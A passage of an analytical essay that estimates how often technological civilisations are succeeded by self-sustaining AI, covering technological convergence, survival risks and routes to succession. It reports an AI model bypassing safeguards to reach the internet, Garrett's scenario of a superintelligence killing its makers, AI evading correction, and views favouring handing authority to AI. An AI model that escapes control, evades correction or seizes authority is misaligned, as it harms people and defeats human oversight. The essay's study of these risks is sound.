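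Shulman and Bostrom infer from the hard-steps model that at most one hard step towards human intelligence has occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor. That rules out a long series of lucky accidents in this period, but a single step could still have been almost impossible. The lack of a second human-level species on Earth is weak evidence either way about how hard human-level intelligence is to evolve, because humans occupy the niche and have outlived all other hominins.

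Shulman and Bostrom conclude that self-indication strongly supports the evolutionary argument and that self-sampling gives it perhaps moderate support. The objection is also weaker against d than against claims about how common intelligent life is, because a technological species already has a working brain to study, however lucky evolution had to be to produce it. Shulman and Bostrom mention close emulation of the human brain as one possible route to AI. Copying a brain may be extremely difficult, but it would not require the same luck again.

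### Does technology converge?

A machine can be possible and still go undiscovered if technology develops differently on each planet. Earth offers a partial test, because human societies developed for thousands of years with little or no contact with each other.

Farming is the clearest case of convergence. *Let's go fishing*, an analysis of how small-scale societies get their food, reports at least eleven regions where people domesticated species independently. According to *Unravelling domestication*, they did so in tropical forests, deserts and high mountains, and started from very different cultures. Writing was invented independently less often. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* gives three or four separate origins, in Mesopotamia, Egypt, China and Mesoamerica, and possibly another in the eastern Pacific. *Progression of the Inevitable* argues that technologies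 appeared in roughly the same order on separate continents.

The separate inventions of farming and writing were not fully independent trials. *Let's go fishing* notes that the first domesticated species appeared at unexpectedly similar times, around the end of the last ice age, after *Homo sapiens* had lived without farming for more than nine-tenths of its history. A shared cause, perhaps the climate, may have prompted farming in several places. The inventors were also all human, so their convergence is good evidence about what humans do in different surroundings but weaker evidence about minds that evolved separately.

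Modern inventors often converge too. (Roughly) Daily (2025) excerpts Brian Potter's essay on inventors who narrowly beat their rivals. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray, and both Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan patented incandescent light bulbs in 1880. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 multiple discoveries and inventions. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* reports that sociologists inferred from such cases that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. But Matt Clancy objects in *How common is independent discovery?* that a list of coincidences shows only that they happen, and that measuring how often would also require counting the ideas that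 only one person had.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2001), in the draft *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, thinks that the lists answer the wrong question. Inventors who arrive at the same device at the same time have usually started from the same knowledge, so their success shows that the device was likely given that knowledge. It does not show that the knowledge itself was likely. In symbols:

P(technique) = P(technique | knowledge) × P(knowledge) + P(technique | no knowledge) × P(no knowledge)

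An invention can be very likely once the science behind it exists and still be rare. Suppose that 1 per cent of farming societies develop the physics behind electric lighting, that 95 per cent of those invent the light bulb, and that no society invents it without the physics. Fewer than one farming society in a hundred would then have light bulbs, even though rival inventors would be common in those that did. A sequence of likely steps can also be much less likely than any single step. Mokyr calculates that ten steps in a row, each with a 95 per cent chance, have only a 60 per cent chance of all happening. He believes that humanity would probably never have had digital computers without the West and its particular way of investigating nature.

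The Industrial Revolution seems to support him, since it began once, in Britain, and spread from there. But its spread also left other regions little time to industrialise independently. Mokyr describes Chinese science as following its own path until European science displaced it. If another region would have industrialised by itself after a further thousand years on average, but British methods reached it within 150, the chance of a second, independent industrial revolution would have been only about 14 per cent. Farming spread slowly and oceans separated many early farmers, so it had time to begin independently in several places. Industry may therefore be quite likely in the long run even though it began only once, but the thousands of years that farming societies went without it suggest that it does not come quickly.

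Most of this dispute does not affect the succession probability, because a technological civilisation by definition has industry and radio, and so has already passed the point at which Mokyr thinks history could most easily have gone another way. The value of d depends on the path from radio to AI. Such a civilisation understands electricity, can make precise components and has people who investigate nature systematically. Given that knowledge, the evidence from multiple inventions is relevant, and it favours convergence.

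Chance could still affect whether and when a civilisation with radio develops computers. Mokyr notes that by the end of the First World War engineers had three workable ways to transmit continuous radio waves: the oscillating arc, the high-frequency alternator and the vacuum tube. He sees no obvious technical reason why the tube had to prevail. The first electronic computers used vacuum tubes, so they might have come later if engineers had settled on arcs or alternators. Tubes would probably still have been developed eventually, because they also amplify weak signals, which telephone engineers needed for long-distance lines. Mokyr also raises the more radical possibility that a different understanding of nature could support a technological society quite unlike ours. A species might understand radio thoroughly and never think of automating calculation.

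In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy thinks that historical accidents strongly affect the timing, order and details of inventions, but that major technological paradigms tend to turn up eventually. He thinks so because people can discover the same regularities of nature by many paths, and because inventors, unlike biological evolution, can look across the range of possibilities. His claim is limited to societies in which technology keeps improving, which he says is "hardly a given". The factor d is also conditional on continued improvement. If Clancy is right, accidents could delay AI by centuries without reducing d much.

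### Fire, hands and dry land

Some planets may have too little oxygen for their inhabitants to develop advanced technology. *The Oxygen Bottleneck for Technospheres* (Balbi and Frank, 2023) argues that advanced technology depends on fire, which needs more oxygen than animals do. Copper melts at 1,083 °C and iron at 1,535 °C. From the first metalworkers to the early industrial era, people reached such temperatures by burning wood or charcoal in air. The table gives the oxygen levels that Balbi and Frank collected from other research.

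| Oxygen, as a share of the air | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | Small multicellular organisms |
| 2% | Animals about 1 mm across, with a simple circulation |
| About 12% | Animals about 3 cm long, like the smallest mammals |
| 16% | Paper will just burn |
| About 18% | Fires start and keep burning in the open |
| 21% | Earth today |
| About 35% | Probably the most that land plants could survive, because of wildfires |

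A planet with roughly 12 to 18 per cent oxygen in its atmosphere could have animals with large brains but no furnaces. Earth may have been in this range for tens of millions of years, around 180 to 200 million years ago. A tool-using species that evolved then could not have cast metal. Balbi and Frank therefore disagree with Miletić, who holds that a planet suited to complex intelligent life already meets the conditions for technology: a metal core and abundant metals, solid ground with plenty of sunlight, and a stable climate.

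Balbi and Frank mention focused sunlight, volcanic heat and natural nuclear reactions as other sources of heat, but a beginner would find all of these harder to use than wood, which is portable and grows almost everywhere. Gases such as fluorine can support combustion in place of oxygen, but they react too readily to build up in an atmosphere. Oxygen is therefore the most likely route to metalworking, though it may not be the only one. The 18 per cent threshold is approximate because it rests on laboratory tests with particular fuels, including paper.

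An underwater species could not make fire at any oxygen level. Balbi and Frank accept that intelligence, communication and simple tools could develop in the sea, but without fire its inhabitants would lack concentrated energy. Tolley (2020), in *Distinguishing Between Biological and Machine Civilization Techno-signatures*, mentions a possible solution, familiar from Arthur C. Clarke's fiction, in which an ocean species comes ashore to use fire. Such a species would also need a body part that can hold tools. Shulman and Bostrom observe that most of Earth's cleverest animals have one, such as a trunk, beak or arm, but that whales and dolphins probably do not.

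All these conditions fall under fc, the term in the Drake equation for the fraction of intelligent species that become technological. They barely affect d, because any civilisation with radio has already met them. But Balbi and Frank suggest that artificial life would also need oxygen in the air to run large-scale industry. That seems too strong, because electric furnaces can melt metal without burning anything, and a society that gets its electricity from sunlight, rivers or nuclear reactors could extract any oxygen it needed from water or rock.

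Fuel is a more serious concern once a civilisation has radio, because it can use up its supply. A species that burned its richest deposits before finding a replacement might understand computers but lack the energy to build and run chip factories. It would still have sunlight, wind and flowing water, so a fuel shortage seems more likely to delay AI than prevent it. The shortage could lower d on a planet where those sources were also weak.

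### From research to running an industry

By late 2026, AI systems on Earth write software, solve mathematical problems and carry out parts of AI research under human direction. This is less biased evidence about d than human evolution is, because people would have been here to see the result even if AI research had failed. The progress therefore counts against the idea that machine reasoning depends on extraordinary luck, and should raise estimates of d for other civilisations as well as ours.

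Evidence about AI's reasoning does not show whether it could maintain the industry a successor would need. AI runs on electricity and on chips that wear out. New chips come from factories that need very pure materials, specialised machines and a steady supply of power. Those machines need parts from other factories, which need metals from mines. People now operate and repair this whole system, with a great deal of help from automation. Designing a better chip does not show that an AI can clear a collapsed mine tunnel or trace a contaminated batch of chemicals.

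Partial automation does not meet the test of independence. Suppose an industrial economy has a thousand indispensable jobs, and machines have a 99.9 per cent chance of being able to do each one. If these chances are statistically independent, the chance that machines can do all thousand is only 37 per cent. In practice they would not be independent, since an AI able to learn 999 of the jobs could probably learn the last one or redesign the process to avoid it. But that assumes the AI has general ability in the physical world, for which success at software and mathematics is only indirect evidence.

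Physical skills are also slower to test. A program can try millions of variations in the time a robot takes to replace one pump. Shulman and Bostrom similarly argue that if intelligence were evolved in real robots instead of simulated ones, repeating important stages of evolution might take millions of years. Engineers have faster methods than evolution and can rehearse many tasks in simulation, but they still have to build the mine or factory to find out whether the simulation was right.

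Tolley is confident that specialised robots will mine asteroids and planets, build "industrial ecosystems" and eventually form civilisations of their own, and he argues that most intelligent species will follow a similar path. His evidence is the rapid improvement of computers and the success of robotic spacecraft. But people built all of these spacecraft on Earth, and none has made a spare part from local rock. Tolley does not expect robots to displace humans on Earth in the foreseeable future.

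Nobody knows how large a self-sufficient machine industry would have to be. Miletić describes a scheme in which robots gather raw materials, an assembler turns them into components, and a factory uses the components to make more robots and assemblers. He cites a range of 30 grams to 500 tonnes for the mass of a machine that can build others of its own kind. The upper figure is nearly 17 million times the lower one, which shows how far such designs are from engineering practice.

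Human industry is still the best reason to think that machines could run a self-sustaining industry. People run mines, power stations and chip factories with ordinary hands and brains, and nothing in those jobs appears to require a human body. AI that does research can also help design the missing robots and processes. The work might take decades or many centuries, and d covers both cases because it has no deadline. A civilisation that needs a thousand years to complete such an industry has as high a d as one that needs fifty, but it has to survive twenty times as long.

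## Whether a civilisation survives long enough to be succeeded

The factor s is the probability that a civilisation lasts until it has built a self-sustaining AI. A civilisation that needs 300 more years to build one will never do so if it ends in 200. A plague that killed the whole species a year after the AI became self-sustaining would not lower s.

The simplest model assumes the same risk of ending every year. If that risk is λ and the road to AI takes T years, then

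s = exp(−λT)

| Annual risk | Chance of surviving 100 years | 300 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | Less than 0.01% |

The chance of surviving long enough depends only on the product λT, so cutting the time needed tenfold helps as much as cutting the annual risk tenfold. If Shostak is right that AI follows radio within a few centuries, a civilisation with a risk of 0.1 per cent a year will probably last long enough to build it. The same civilisation probably won't last long enough to automate its mines and factories if that takes a thousand years.

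The table assumes that all civilisations face the same risk. If the risk varies between them, the average chance of survival is higher than the table shows. Suppose half have an annual risk of 0.1 per cent and half 1.9 per cent. The average risk is 1 per cent, for which the table gives 5 per cent survival after 300 years. With this split, 37 per cent would survive, nearly all of them from the safer half.

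### Dangers that come with progress

Reaching AI sooner raises s only if the annual risk does not rise enough to offset the shorter time. Many of the worst dangers come from technology, and a civilisation that reaches AI in 100 years passes through much the same inventions as one that takes 300. If the faster pace triples the annual risk from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, 74 per cent of civilisations survive either way. The danger may also depend almost entirely on the inventions themselves, not the time between them. If each of three inventions has a 10 per cent chance of destroying the civilisation that makes it, 73 per cent of civilisations survive all three at any pace. A faster pace could lower that figure, because it leaves less time to prepare defences.

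A civilisation that builds a successor sooner spends less time exposed to asteroids and volcanoes, which strike at a rate that doesn't depend on its technology, but these are a small part of the problem. *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (Bailey 2023) cites a 2019 estimate that humanity's chance of extinction from natural causes in any year is less than one in 14,000, and probably less than one in 87,000. Over 300 years, those limits amount to about 2 per cent and 0.3 per cent. Bailey warns that a species' own history understates such risks, because nobody survives an extinction to record it. But even if the true risk were ten times the lower limit, natural disasters would end only about 3 per cent of civilisations in 300 years.

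### War, disease and environmental damage

Nobody has a reliable figure for the risk of nuclear war. Two rival countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949 without fighting a nuclear war. That record is compatible with an annual risk close to zero, but even an annual risk of nearly 4 per cent would leave a 5 per cent chance of 77 years without nuclear war. At that higher risk, fewer than one civilisation in 100,000 would avoid nuclear war for three centuries.

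Bailey considers nuclear weapons an unlikely Great Filter, partly because humanity has already survived them. By his own reasoning about selection effects, that survival is weak evidence about wars that would leave no survivors. His stronger reasons are that nuclear powers fear retaliation and that the weapons are hard to make. Even a nuclear war might not end the species. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) cites research on a famine after nuclear war that would affect more than five billion people. If all of them died, about three billion would remain.

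Engineered disease could give many more people similar power. The physician Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, splits the annual risk into E, the number of people or groups able to end a civilisation, and P, the chance that each of them does so in a given year. The annual risk is roughly E × P, and half of civilisations end within about 0.7/(E × P) years. For nuclear weapons he sets E at about 2, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. A median survival of 1,000 years requires each leader to have less than about one chance in 3,000 of starting a nuclear war that ends civilisation in any year.

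To estimate how large E might become, Sotos counted the names on scientific articles about genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. About 180,000 appeared on five or more. Few of these people engineer organisms, but many might be able to use a dangerous technique if somebody discovered one. If all of them could, and P were one in ten million, half of all civilisations would end within 39 years and fewer than 1 per cent would last 300. If P were one in a billion, 95 per cent would last 300 years. Nobody has measured P, so the model shows how quickly the danger grows with the number of capable people, but not how great it is.

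The number of capable people could also grow, and Sotos calculates that growth of 1 per cent a year would cut a median survival of 600 years to about 190. Better defences would reduce E, though he argues that they usually lag behind the means of attack and that a civilisation must distribute a remedy before an outbreak takes hold. But he assumes that every attack succeeds, and he counts a civilisation as ended once it can no longer communicate between the stars, which requires far less damage than extinction.

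Sotos calculates that after 80 times the median survival time, only one civilisation in 10^24 would remain, few enough to explain an empty universe. That result holds only if every civilisation faces the same risk forever. If one in a million perfected its defences early, about one in a million would survive.

Environmental limits are harder still to express as an annual risk. Frank and Sullivan (2013), in *Sustainability and the Astrobiological Perspective*, start with a species that harvests a renewable source of energy, such as forests. When the species takes too much, the resource shrinks and the population follows, which lets the resource recover. Population and resource settle into balance after a few swings of decreasing size. The paper then adds the species' effect on its planet, measured against natural influences such as volcanoes. On one path, population and energy use can push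 the climate into a new state faster than the species can adapt, and its technology and population collapse. On another, the species levels off at a smaller population with advanced technology before it does that damage. Both paths are schematic, and the paper gives no odds for either.

They do cite an estimate that Earth would lose three-quarters of its species in 200 to 600 years if present losses continued. Environmental damage on that scale could therefore come at about the same time as AI on Shostak's timetable, or several centuries later. Bailey thinks climate change is too slow to be a Great Filter because a species has time to respond, though he doubts that it will. He also expects climate change to make war more likely, so the hazards are not independent.

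### Collapse and recovery

Extinction ends a species' chance of producing a successor, but a collapse may only delay one. A species that rebuilds its industry counts here as the same civilisation. Suppose a civilisation needs 300 years to reach AI and has a 1 per cent risk of collapse each year. If every collapse is permanent, s is 5 per cent. If it recovers from nine collapses in ten and keeps all its progress, the annual risk of a permanent end falls to 0.1 per cent and s rises to 74 per cent. If it recovers just as often but must restart the 300 years each time, s is 34 per cent.

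Blanco and colleagues simulated ten possible futures for Earth over 1,000 years, running each 200 times. In their model, a civilisation uses up a stock of resources at a steady rate and collapses if the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. It then loses part of its technology, remains inactive for decades and restarts with part of its original stock. Seven of the ten futures collapsed in every run, yet these civilisations were active 38 to 91 per cent of the time. The results can't show how likely collapse or recovery is, because Blanco and colleagues assumed the hazards and programmed resources to return after each collapse.

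The simulations are more useful for showing that a civilisation can recover repeatedly without getting any closer to AI. In an authoritarian future named "Big Brother is Watching", each collapse destroys 40 per cent of the civilisation's technology. It then has enough resources for about 50 years of growth, which restore technology equal to a tenth of today's level. It collapses about ten times in the thousand years, and by the end its technology peaks at only about a quarter of where it started. Blanco and colleagues did not include the share of technology that survives a collapse in their sensitivity tests, because it hardly affects how long a civilisation stays active. But that share could determine whether the civilisation produces an AI successor.

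Rahvar and Rouhani list the Roman Empires and the Maya among civilisations that never recovered from collapse, and China, Greece, Egypt and Iran among those that revived in a new form. All of these collapses were regional, so people elsewhere kept their skills, and none involved an industrial society. Rahvar and Rouhani warn that in a connected world, civilisation could collapse across the whole planet at once.

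A second industrialisation would lack the richest coal seams and ores, and the first came slowly even with those deposits untouched. But survivors would still have renewable energy, could salvage refined metal from ruined cities, and would know that engines and radios were possible. Blanco and colleagues describe proposals for "recovery kits" of essential knowledge, and point to the Svalbard seed vault, which holds more than a million samples. They add that survivors would have to understand what they found, and that instructions do not replace practical skill.

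Rebuilding therefore seems possible if enough people survive, though it might be slow. Over 10,000 years, 11 per cent of surviving populations would die out at the lower of the two natural extinction rates Bailey cites, and 51 per cent at the higher. Once industry returned, the civilisation would face nuclear weapons and engineered disease again.

### Garrett's race between AI and settlement

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the astronomer Garrett proposes that AI ends nearly all technological civilisations. He assumes that each one develops AI early and, soon afterwards, a superintelligence that far surpasses its makers. In his scenario, rival groups turn the first AI systems into weapons, and these make decisions so quickly that a conflict could escalate into thermonuclear war without anyone intending it. A civilisation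 that avoids such a war still faces a superintelligence that no longer needs biological support. The superintelligence might treat its makers as a nuisance that takes up energy and space, and could kill them with an engineered virus.

Garrett argues that a species living on several planets would be safer, because if disaster struck one, the others could survive and learn from it. The species could also test dangerous AI on isolated outposts. But AI research is mostly computation, whereas settling space takes energy and materials in a hostile environment. He thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement might take many decades or centuries. He expects AI to come first in other civilisations too. If disaster strikes before settlement, a civilisation that communicates by radio lasts about 100 to 200 years.

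Garrett then puts this lifetime, L, into the Drake equation. He uses 0.1 a year for the product of the astronomical terms and an optimistic 0.1 for the product of the three terms covering life, intelligence and technology. At these values, one new civilisation appears every century, and the number in the Galaxy at any time is about 0.01 L (with L in years), or one or two. He considers this consistent with the failure of searches to find any.

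Consistency with the silence is weak support, because the silence constrains only the product of how long civilisations last and how often they arise. Rahvar and Rouhani's upper limit of 5,000 years is higher than Garrett's figure mainly because their assumptions produce a new civilisation every 5,000 years instead of every 100. Garrett acknowledges that biologists suggest much lower probabilities for life and intelligence arising. If the combined probability were one in 10,000 instead of one in ten, civilisations could last 100,000 years and there would still be only one at a time.

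Garrett has since suggested, in *Blink and you'll miss it* and again in *SETI's blind spot* (2026), that the silence may reflect short detectable phases instead of a scarcity of civilisations. *Blink and you'll miss it* treats 100 to 200 years as the time for which a civilisation's technology is detectable, not as its lifetime. That period could therefore end with the civilisation's death or with its move to quieter technology.

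Even if the 2024 figure is right, what it means for succession depends on what ends the biological phase. Garrett says that an AI-driven nuclear war would destroy both biological and artificial civilisation, so it lowers s. A superintelligence that kills its makers with a virus would survive them. If it can run its own industry, the case counts towards both s and b. If it can design a virus but still needs people to repair its power stations, it will stop soon after they die, and the disaster counts against s.

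A biological phase of 150 years is therefore compatible with almost any value of s, just as Shostak's timetable is compatible with almost any value of q. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) raises the related objection that Garrett's window may apply to biological civilisations but not to the machines that supersede them. Garrett says such machines would be especially well suited to spreading through the Galaxy, which should make many of them visible.

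Settlement also protects against some of these dangers better than others. If one planet has a 5 per cent chance of lasting 300 years, ten planets with independent risks have a 40 per cent chance that at least one does. Distance might keep war and disease from spreading, but a reader commenting on Centauri Dreams objects that a superintelligence would reach any colony before its human settlers did. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* dates the end of the fragile period to the arrival of autonomous, AI-run industry in space. On that view, safety depends on machines that can build away from the home planet, whether or not anyone settles elsewhere.

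### Falling birth rates

In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) proposes a peaceful end in which a species has too few children to replace itself. The world's fertility rate fell from 5.3 children per woman in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, and a stable population needs about 2.1. Dougan extends the trend to 1.5 in 2100 and a long-term level of 1.35. Each generation would then be about 64 per cent as large as the one before, so the population would fall by 90 per cent about every 150 years. He forecasts 10 million people in 2549, 10,000 in 3002 and the last person in 3607. If fertility settled at 0.6, which he gives as South Korea's present rate, the population would reach 10,000 by 2434.

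Dougan thinks four causes of low birth rates would apply to other intelligent species. A species at the top of its food chain has few offspring, medicine keeps more of them alive, contraception gives parents a choice, and prosperity offers them other things to do. He calls the last cause the most controversial. The first doesn't explain extinction, because lions and whales have few young and still replace themselves.

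The forecast also requires fertility to stay low everywhere for more than a thousand years. A group of 10 million people, a thousandth of the world's population at its peak, that continued to average 2.8 children per woman would grow by about 1 per cent a year and number 10 billion after some 700 years. By then Dougan expects fewer than a million people in the whole world. He replies that fertility is falling sharply even in the regions where it remains high, and that no advanced economy has ever reversed a decline. The baby boom after the Second World War did temporarily reverse one in several rich countries. Dougan concedes that populations might rebound as they shrink, but sees no evidence for it and expects machines to keep life comfortable enough to prevent it. He also assumes that people facing extinction would reject cloning and other artificial means of reproduction, but another species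 might accept them.

Depopulation is a slow hazard. In Dougan's main forecast, there are still a billion people in 2300, fifty years after the latest date Shostak mentioned for AI. Depopulation could lower s if AI took much longer, because a shrinking, ageing population might have too few researchers and workers to maintain complex technology.

Dougan expects machines to take over more and more work as the population shrinks, but to stop when the last person dies. He argues that they will remain tools because they will never become conscious, and that if machines elsewhere had become conscious, we would see them colonising the Galaxy. But if few civilisations build advanced machines, or if conscious machines would not spread visibly, the absence of visible colonisation is not evidence about whether machines can be conscious.

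Whether machines would continue also doesn't depend on whether they are conscious. Bacteria repair and reproduce themselves without, as far as anyone knows, being conscious. A factory that orders its own materials and builds its own replacements would keep running even if nobody wanted its products, unless it needed a person to authorise the next job or fix an unfamiliar fault. A shrinking population would have good reason to automate those tasks too, since it would have fewer people to do them.

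## Whether a civilisation would build a successor

The factor b is the chance that a civilisation able to build a self-sustaining AI does so, multiplied by the chance that the AI then comes to direct its own affairs. If those chances are 90 and 30 per cent, b is 27 per cent. Writers who think succession is inevitable usually argue that someone will build such an AI, and say much less about why its makers would lose or give up control.

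### Does intelligence always improve?

Steven Dick bases his case for a postbiological universe on his Intelligence Principle. He holds that the main force behind cultural evolution is the effort to maintain, improve and pass on knowledge and intelligence, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". He argues that this happens because people, groups and societies that know more gain an advantage over their rivals. He gives the example of *Homo sapiens* outcompeting other human species through greater intelligence. Dick writes that a society with the chance to become more intelligent will therefore take it, "or fail to do so at its own peril".

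In *Don't expect ET to be like us*, Dick (2008) lists four assumptions behind this view of the universe: intelligence is the central driving force of cultural evolution, machines can match human intelligence, cultural evolution makes long-term progress, and postbiological minds do not undergo cultural evolution. He concedes that the argument lacks "deductive rigour", and adds that the argument that extraterrestrials exist lacks it too.

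The assumption about the driving force matters most to b and is hard to test. Societies also pursue comfort, status, religion and security, which sometimes conflict with learning more. The peril Dick describes also requires a competitor. A species with a single government and no rivals could leave its intelligence unchanged without anyone overtaking it.

Dick allows that Moravec and Kurzweil may underestimate moral resistance, since replacing the species is a far graver matter than abortion, which already divides the United States. He also mentions the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, who wants governments to regulate biotechnology to preserve human nature. Dick replies that such objections may weaken over the long term as the Intelligence Principle takes effect. This reply assumes that the principle will prevail over moral objections, which is the point in dispute.

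Even if the principle is true, a society could become more intelligent by acquiring better tools rather than by building a successor. Dick describes a scenario of Frank Tipler's in which self-reproducing machines of roughly human intelligence colonise the Galaxy while a biological species stays in control. That species would have greatly extended its intelligence without producing a successor. Dick therefore needs the further claim that societies with self-directing machines outcompete societies whose machines take orders. This might be true in a war, where waiting for approval takes time. In other settings, a machine with its own aims may be less useful to the society that built it.

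In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. On this view, short-term decisions about research affect only the order in which people obtain these capabilities. Even if nobody works on a technology directly, general advances in instruments and understanding eventually make it so easy to develop that "even a tiny effort will succeed".

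Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop however long people tried, or people might never develop it even though research continued elsewhere. Research might also stop before it was complete, in which case the conjecture's condition would not be met. Bostrom adds that a civilisation that obtains a capability won't necessarily use it in a particular way, or at all.

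The conjecture is therefore weak evidence that a civilisation would let an AI direct itself, but stronger evidence that refusing to build one gets harder over time. A ban might at first need to restrain only a few enormous laboratories, but it would have to restrain small groups as well once knowledge spread and equipment became cheaper. A civilisation could avoid this by halting research across many fields, but it would lose everything else that research might have brought.

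### Four routes to a successor

A civilisation could deliberately replace itself with machines, lose control of them, gradually hand over its work and decisions to them, or merge with them.

Some people would welcome the deliberate replacement of humans by AI. In Scientific American's *Microbes, Natural Intelligence and Artificial Intelligence*, the astronomer Avi Loeb argues that the future belongs to AI and that people should not be nostalgic for their present stage of evolution. He imagines artificial minds promoting human goals across the universe "as if they were our children". Deliberate replacement would require the people who control the technology to want it, and everyone else to agree or be unable to stop them. The machines would become successors once nobody could overrule them. Loeb's example of AI aboard small satellites would qualify as a successor only if those satellites,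 or others like them, could build their own replacements.

It is hard to tell how many of the people building AI expect or want such an outcome. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI laboratory who thought that a superintelligence would rule humanity permanently. He did not prefer this, but he saw no alternative and feared extinction more. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a dispute in November 2026 over whether people should willingly step aside. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, the report cited unnamed sources who said that some employees of Anthropic, an American company that builds some of the most capable AI systems, believed humans would, and should, hand over authority safely.

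Anthropic disputed this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the suggestion that he favours such a transfer "absurd", according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He argued that the case against autocracy applies equally to government by AI. Leaders of its rivals OpenAI and Meta have also publicly opposed giving AI control of society. One conversation and anonymous reports cannot show how common support for a transfer is, but they suggest that some builders would accept a successor as the lesser evil. This motive differs from Loeb's enthusiasm but could lead to the same result.

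Loss of control requires an AI that evades correction and can keep doing so. To become a successor, it must also be able to maintain itself. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI paused work on most of its capable models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. This was a failure of control, but the model still depended on people for electricity and chips. An AI that escaped at this stage would need people to keep working for it, as Butler's machines did, until it had an industry of its own. People might regain control before then, or the industry might break down.

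In a gradual transfer, nobody has to decide on succession or make a dramatic mistake. People delegate a task because a machine does it better or more cheaply, and later delegate the supervision of that task for the same reason. If they handed over 5 per cent of their remaining decisions every decade, they would still make about 21 per cent of the original total after 300 years and 0.6 per cent after 1,000. For this route to produce a successor, people must also lose the ability to take the decisions back. A parliament might keep the legal power to overrule its machines, but the machines would direct their own affairs in practice if its members no longer understood the plans they approved, or if switching the machines off would mean starvation.

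Amodei distinguishes handing government to AI from letting it drive a car or design a cancer drug. The distinction is sound for any single task, but gradual transfer would consist of thousands of such tasks. *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi's survey of the debate, quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as roon on the pressure behind this transfer. He says that organisations converge on advancing AI and giving more of themselves to it, whatever goals they start with. In the same survey, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, asks for reports on how much of the relevant work companies have automated, so that governments can see how far the transfer has gone.

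Merging is easier for people to accept, because they may regard an implant or a scanned copy as a continuation of themselves. Kurzweil expects people to choose it. The technology would have to preserve enough of a person to make merging attractive, and nobody has shown that uploading can do this. The result would count as an AI successor only if artificially designed minds eventually took charge. That could happen gradually, if the artificial parts of each mind came to do most of the thinking and people copied those parts without the rest.

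A civilisation that blocks one route may still take another. If deliberate replacement, loss of control and gradual transfer each had a 30 per cent chance of producing a successor, and the chances were independent, the chance that at least one did so would be 66 per cent. In practice, the chances might not be independent, because the quality of a civilisation's institutions might determine whether all three routes are blocked or open.

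### Competition between builders

Suppose ten actors, such as companies or states, could each build a self-directing AI, and each has a 90 per cent chance of abstaining. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten abstain is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. The table gives the result for other cases.

| Chance that each actor abstains | All of 3 abstain | All of 10 abstain | All of 100 abstain |
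|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% | Less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% |

If each of a hundred independent actors has a 99 per cent chance of abstaining, there is still about a 63 per cent chance that at least one will build a successor. Whether a civilisation builds one therefore depends more on its most willing actor than on the attitudes of the majority.

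If a treaty links the ten actors' decisions so closely that they either all abstain or all build, the chance that all abstain rises to 90 per cent, though each actor is no more cautious than before. A single government has the same effect because it replaces ten decisions with one. But each later government must make that decision again, and if ten successive governments each have an independent 90 per cent chance of abstaining, the chance that they all abstain is again 35 per cent.

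Expensive hardware reduces the number of actors who can build a successor. If only three of the ten can afford the chips and power, the chance that all three abstain rises to 73 per cent, and inspectors have fewer sites to visit. Both advantages would disappear if prices fell far enough for the other seven to build one too.

Fear of a rival links the actors' decisions in a more dangerous way, because each is less likely to abstain if it suspects that another has already started. If that suspicion lowers each actor's chance of abstaining to 70 per cent, the chance that all ten abstain is about 3 per cent. A treaty therefore needs a way to reassure its members that the others are complying.

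The number of competing actors could vary greatly between species. Humans have rival companies and states, but another technological species might have one government, or none that we would recognise. Civilisations that survive until they can build a successor may also have learned to cooperate, which would make them better than average at keeping a treaty on AI.

### How well earlier restrictions held

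People have restricted dangerous or objectionable technologies before, with mixed results. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined it but ran a large secret weapons programme until the early 1990s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons without eliminating them. Five countries had tested nuclear weapons when it opened for signature in 1968, and nine have them today, far fewer than could have built them. South Africa dismantled the small arsenal it had made.

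Restrictions on human cloning and embryo editing have faced less military and commercial pressure. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and nobody has since produced a confirmed human clone. In 2018, however, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. The prohibition did not prevent the births, though a court later jailed him.

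Restrictions seem to hold best when few people want the technology and breaking the rules brings little power over rivals. AI offers wealth and military strength, so nuclear and biological weapons are closer comparisons than cloning. AI software is easier to copy than a bomb, although the most advanced chips, like enriched uranium, come from large factories that are hard to hide. None of these restrictions is old enough to show whether one can last a thousand years. Even if a treaty limited the number of builders to nine, any of them could still produce a successor.

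### Restraint and rivalry in 2026

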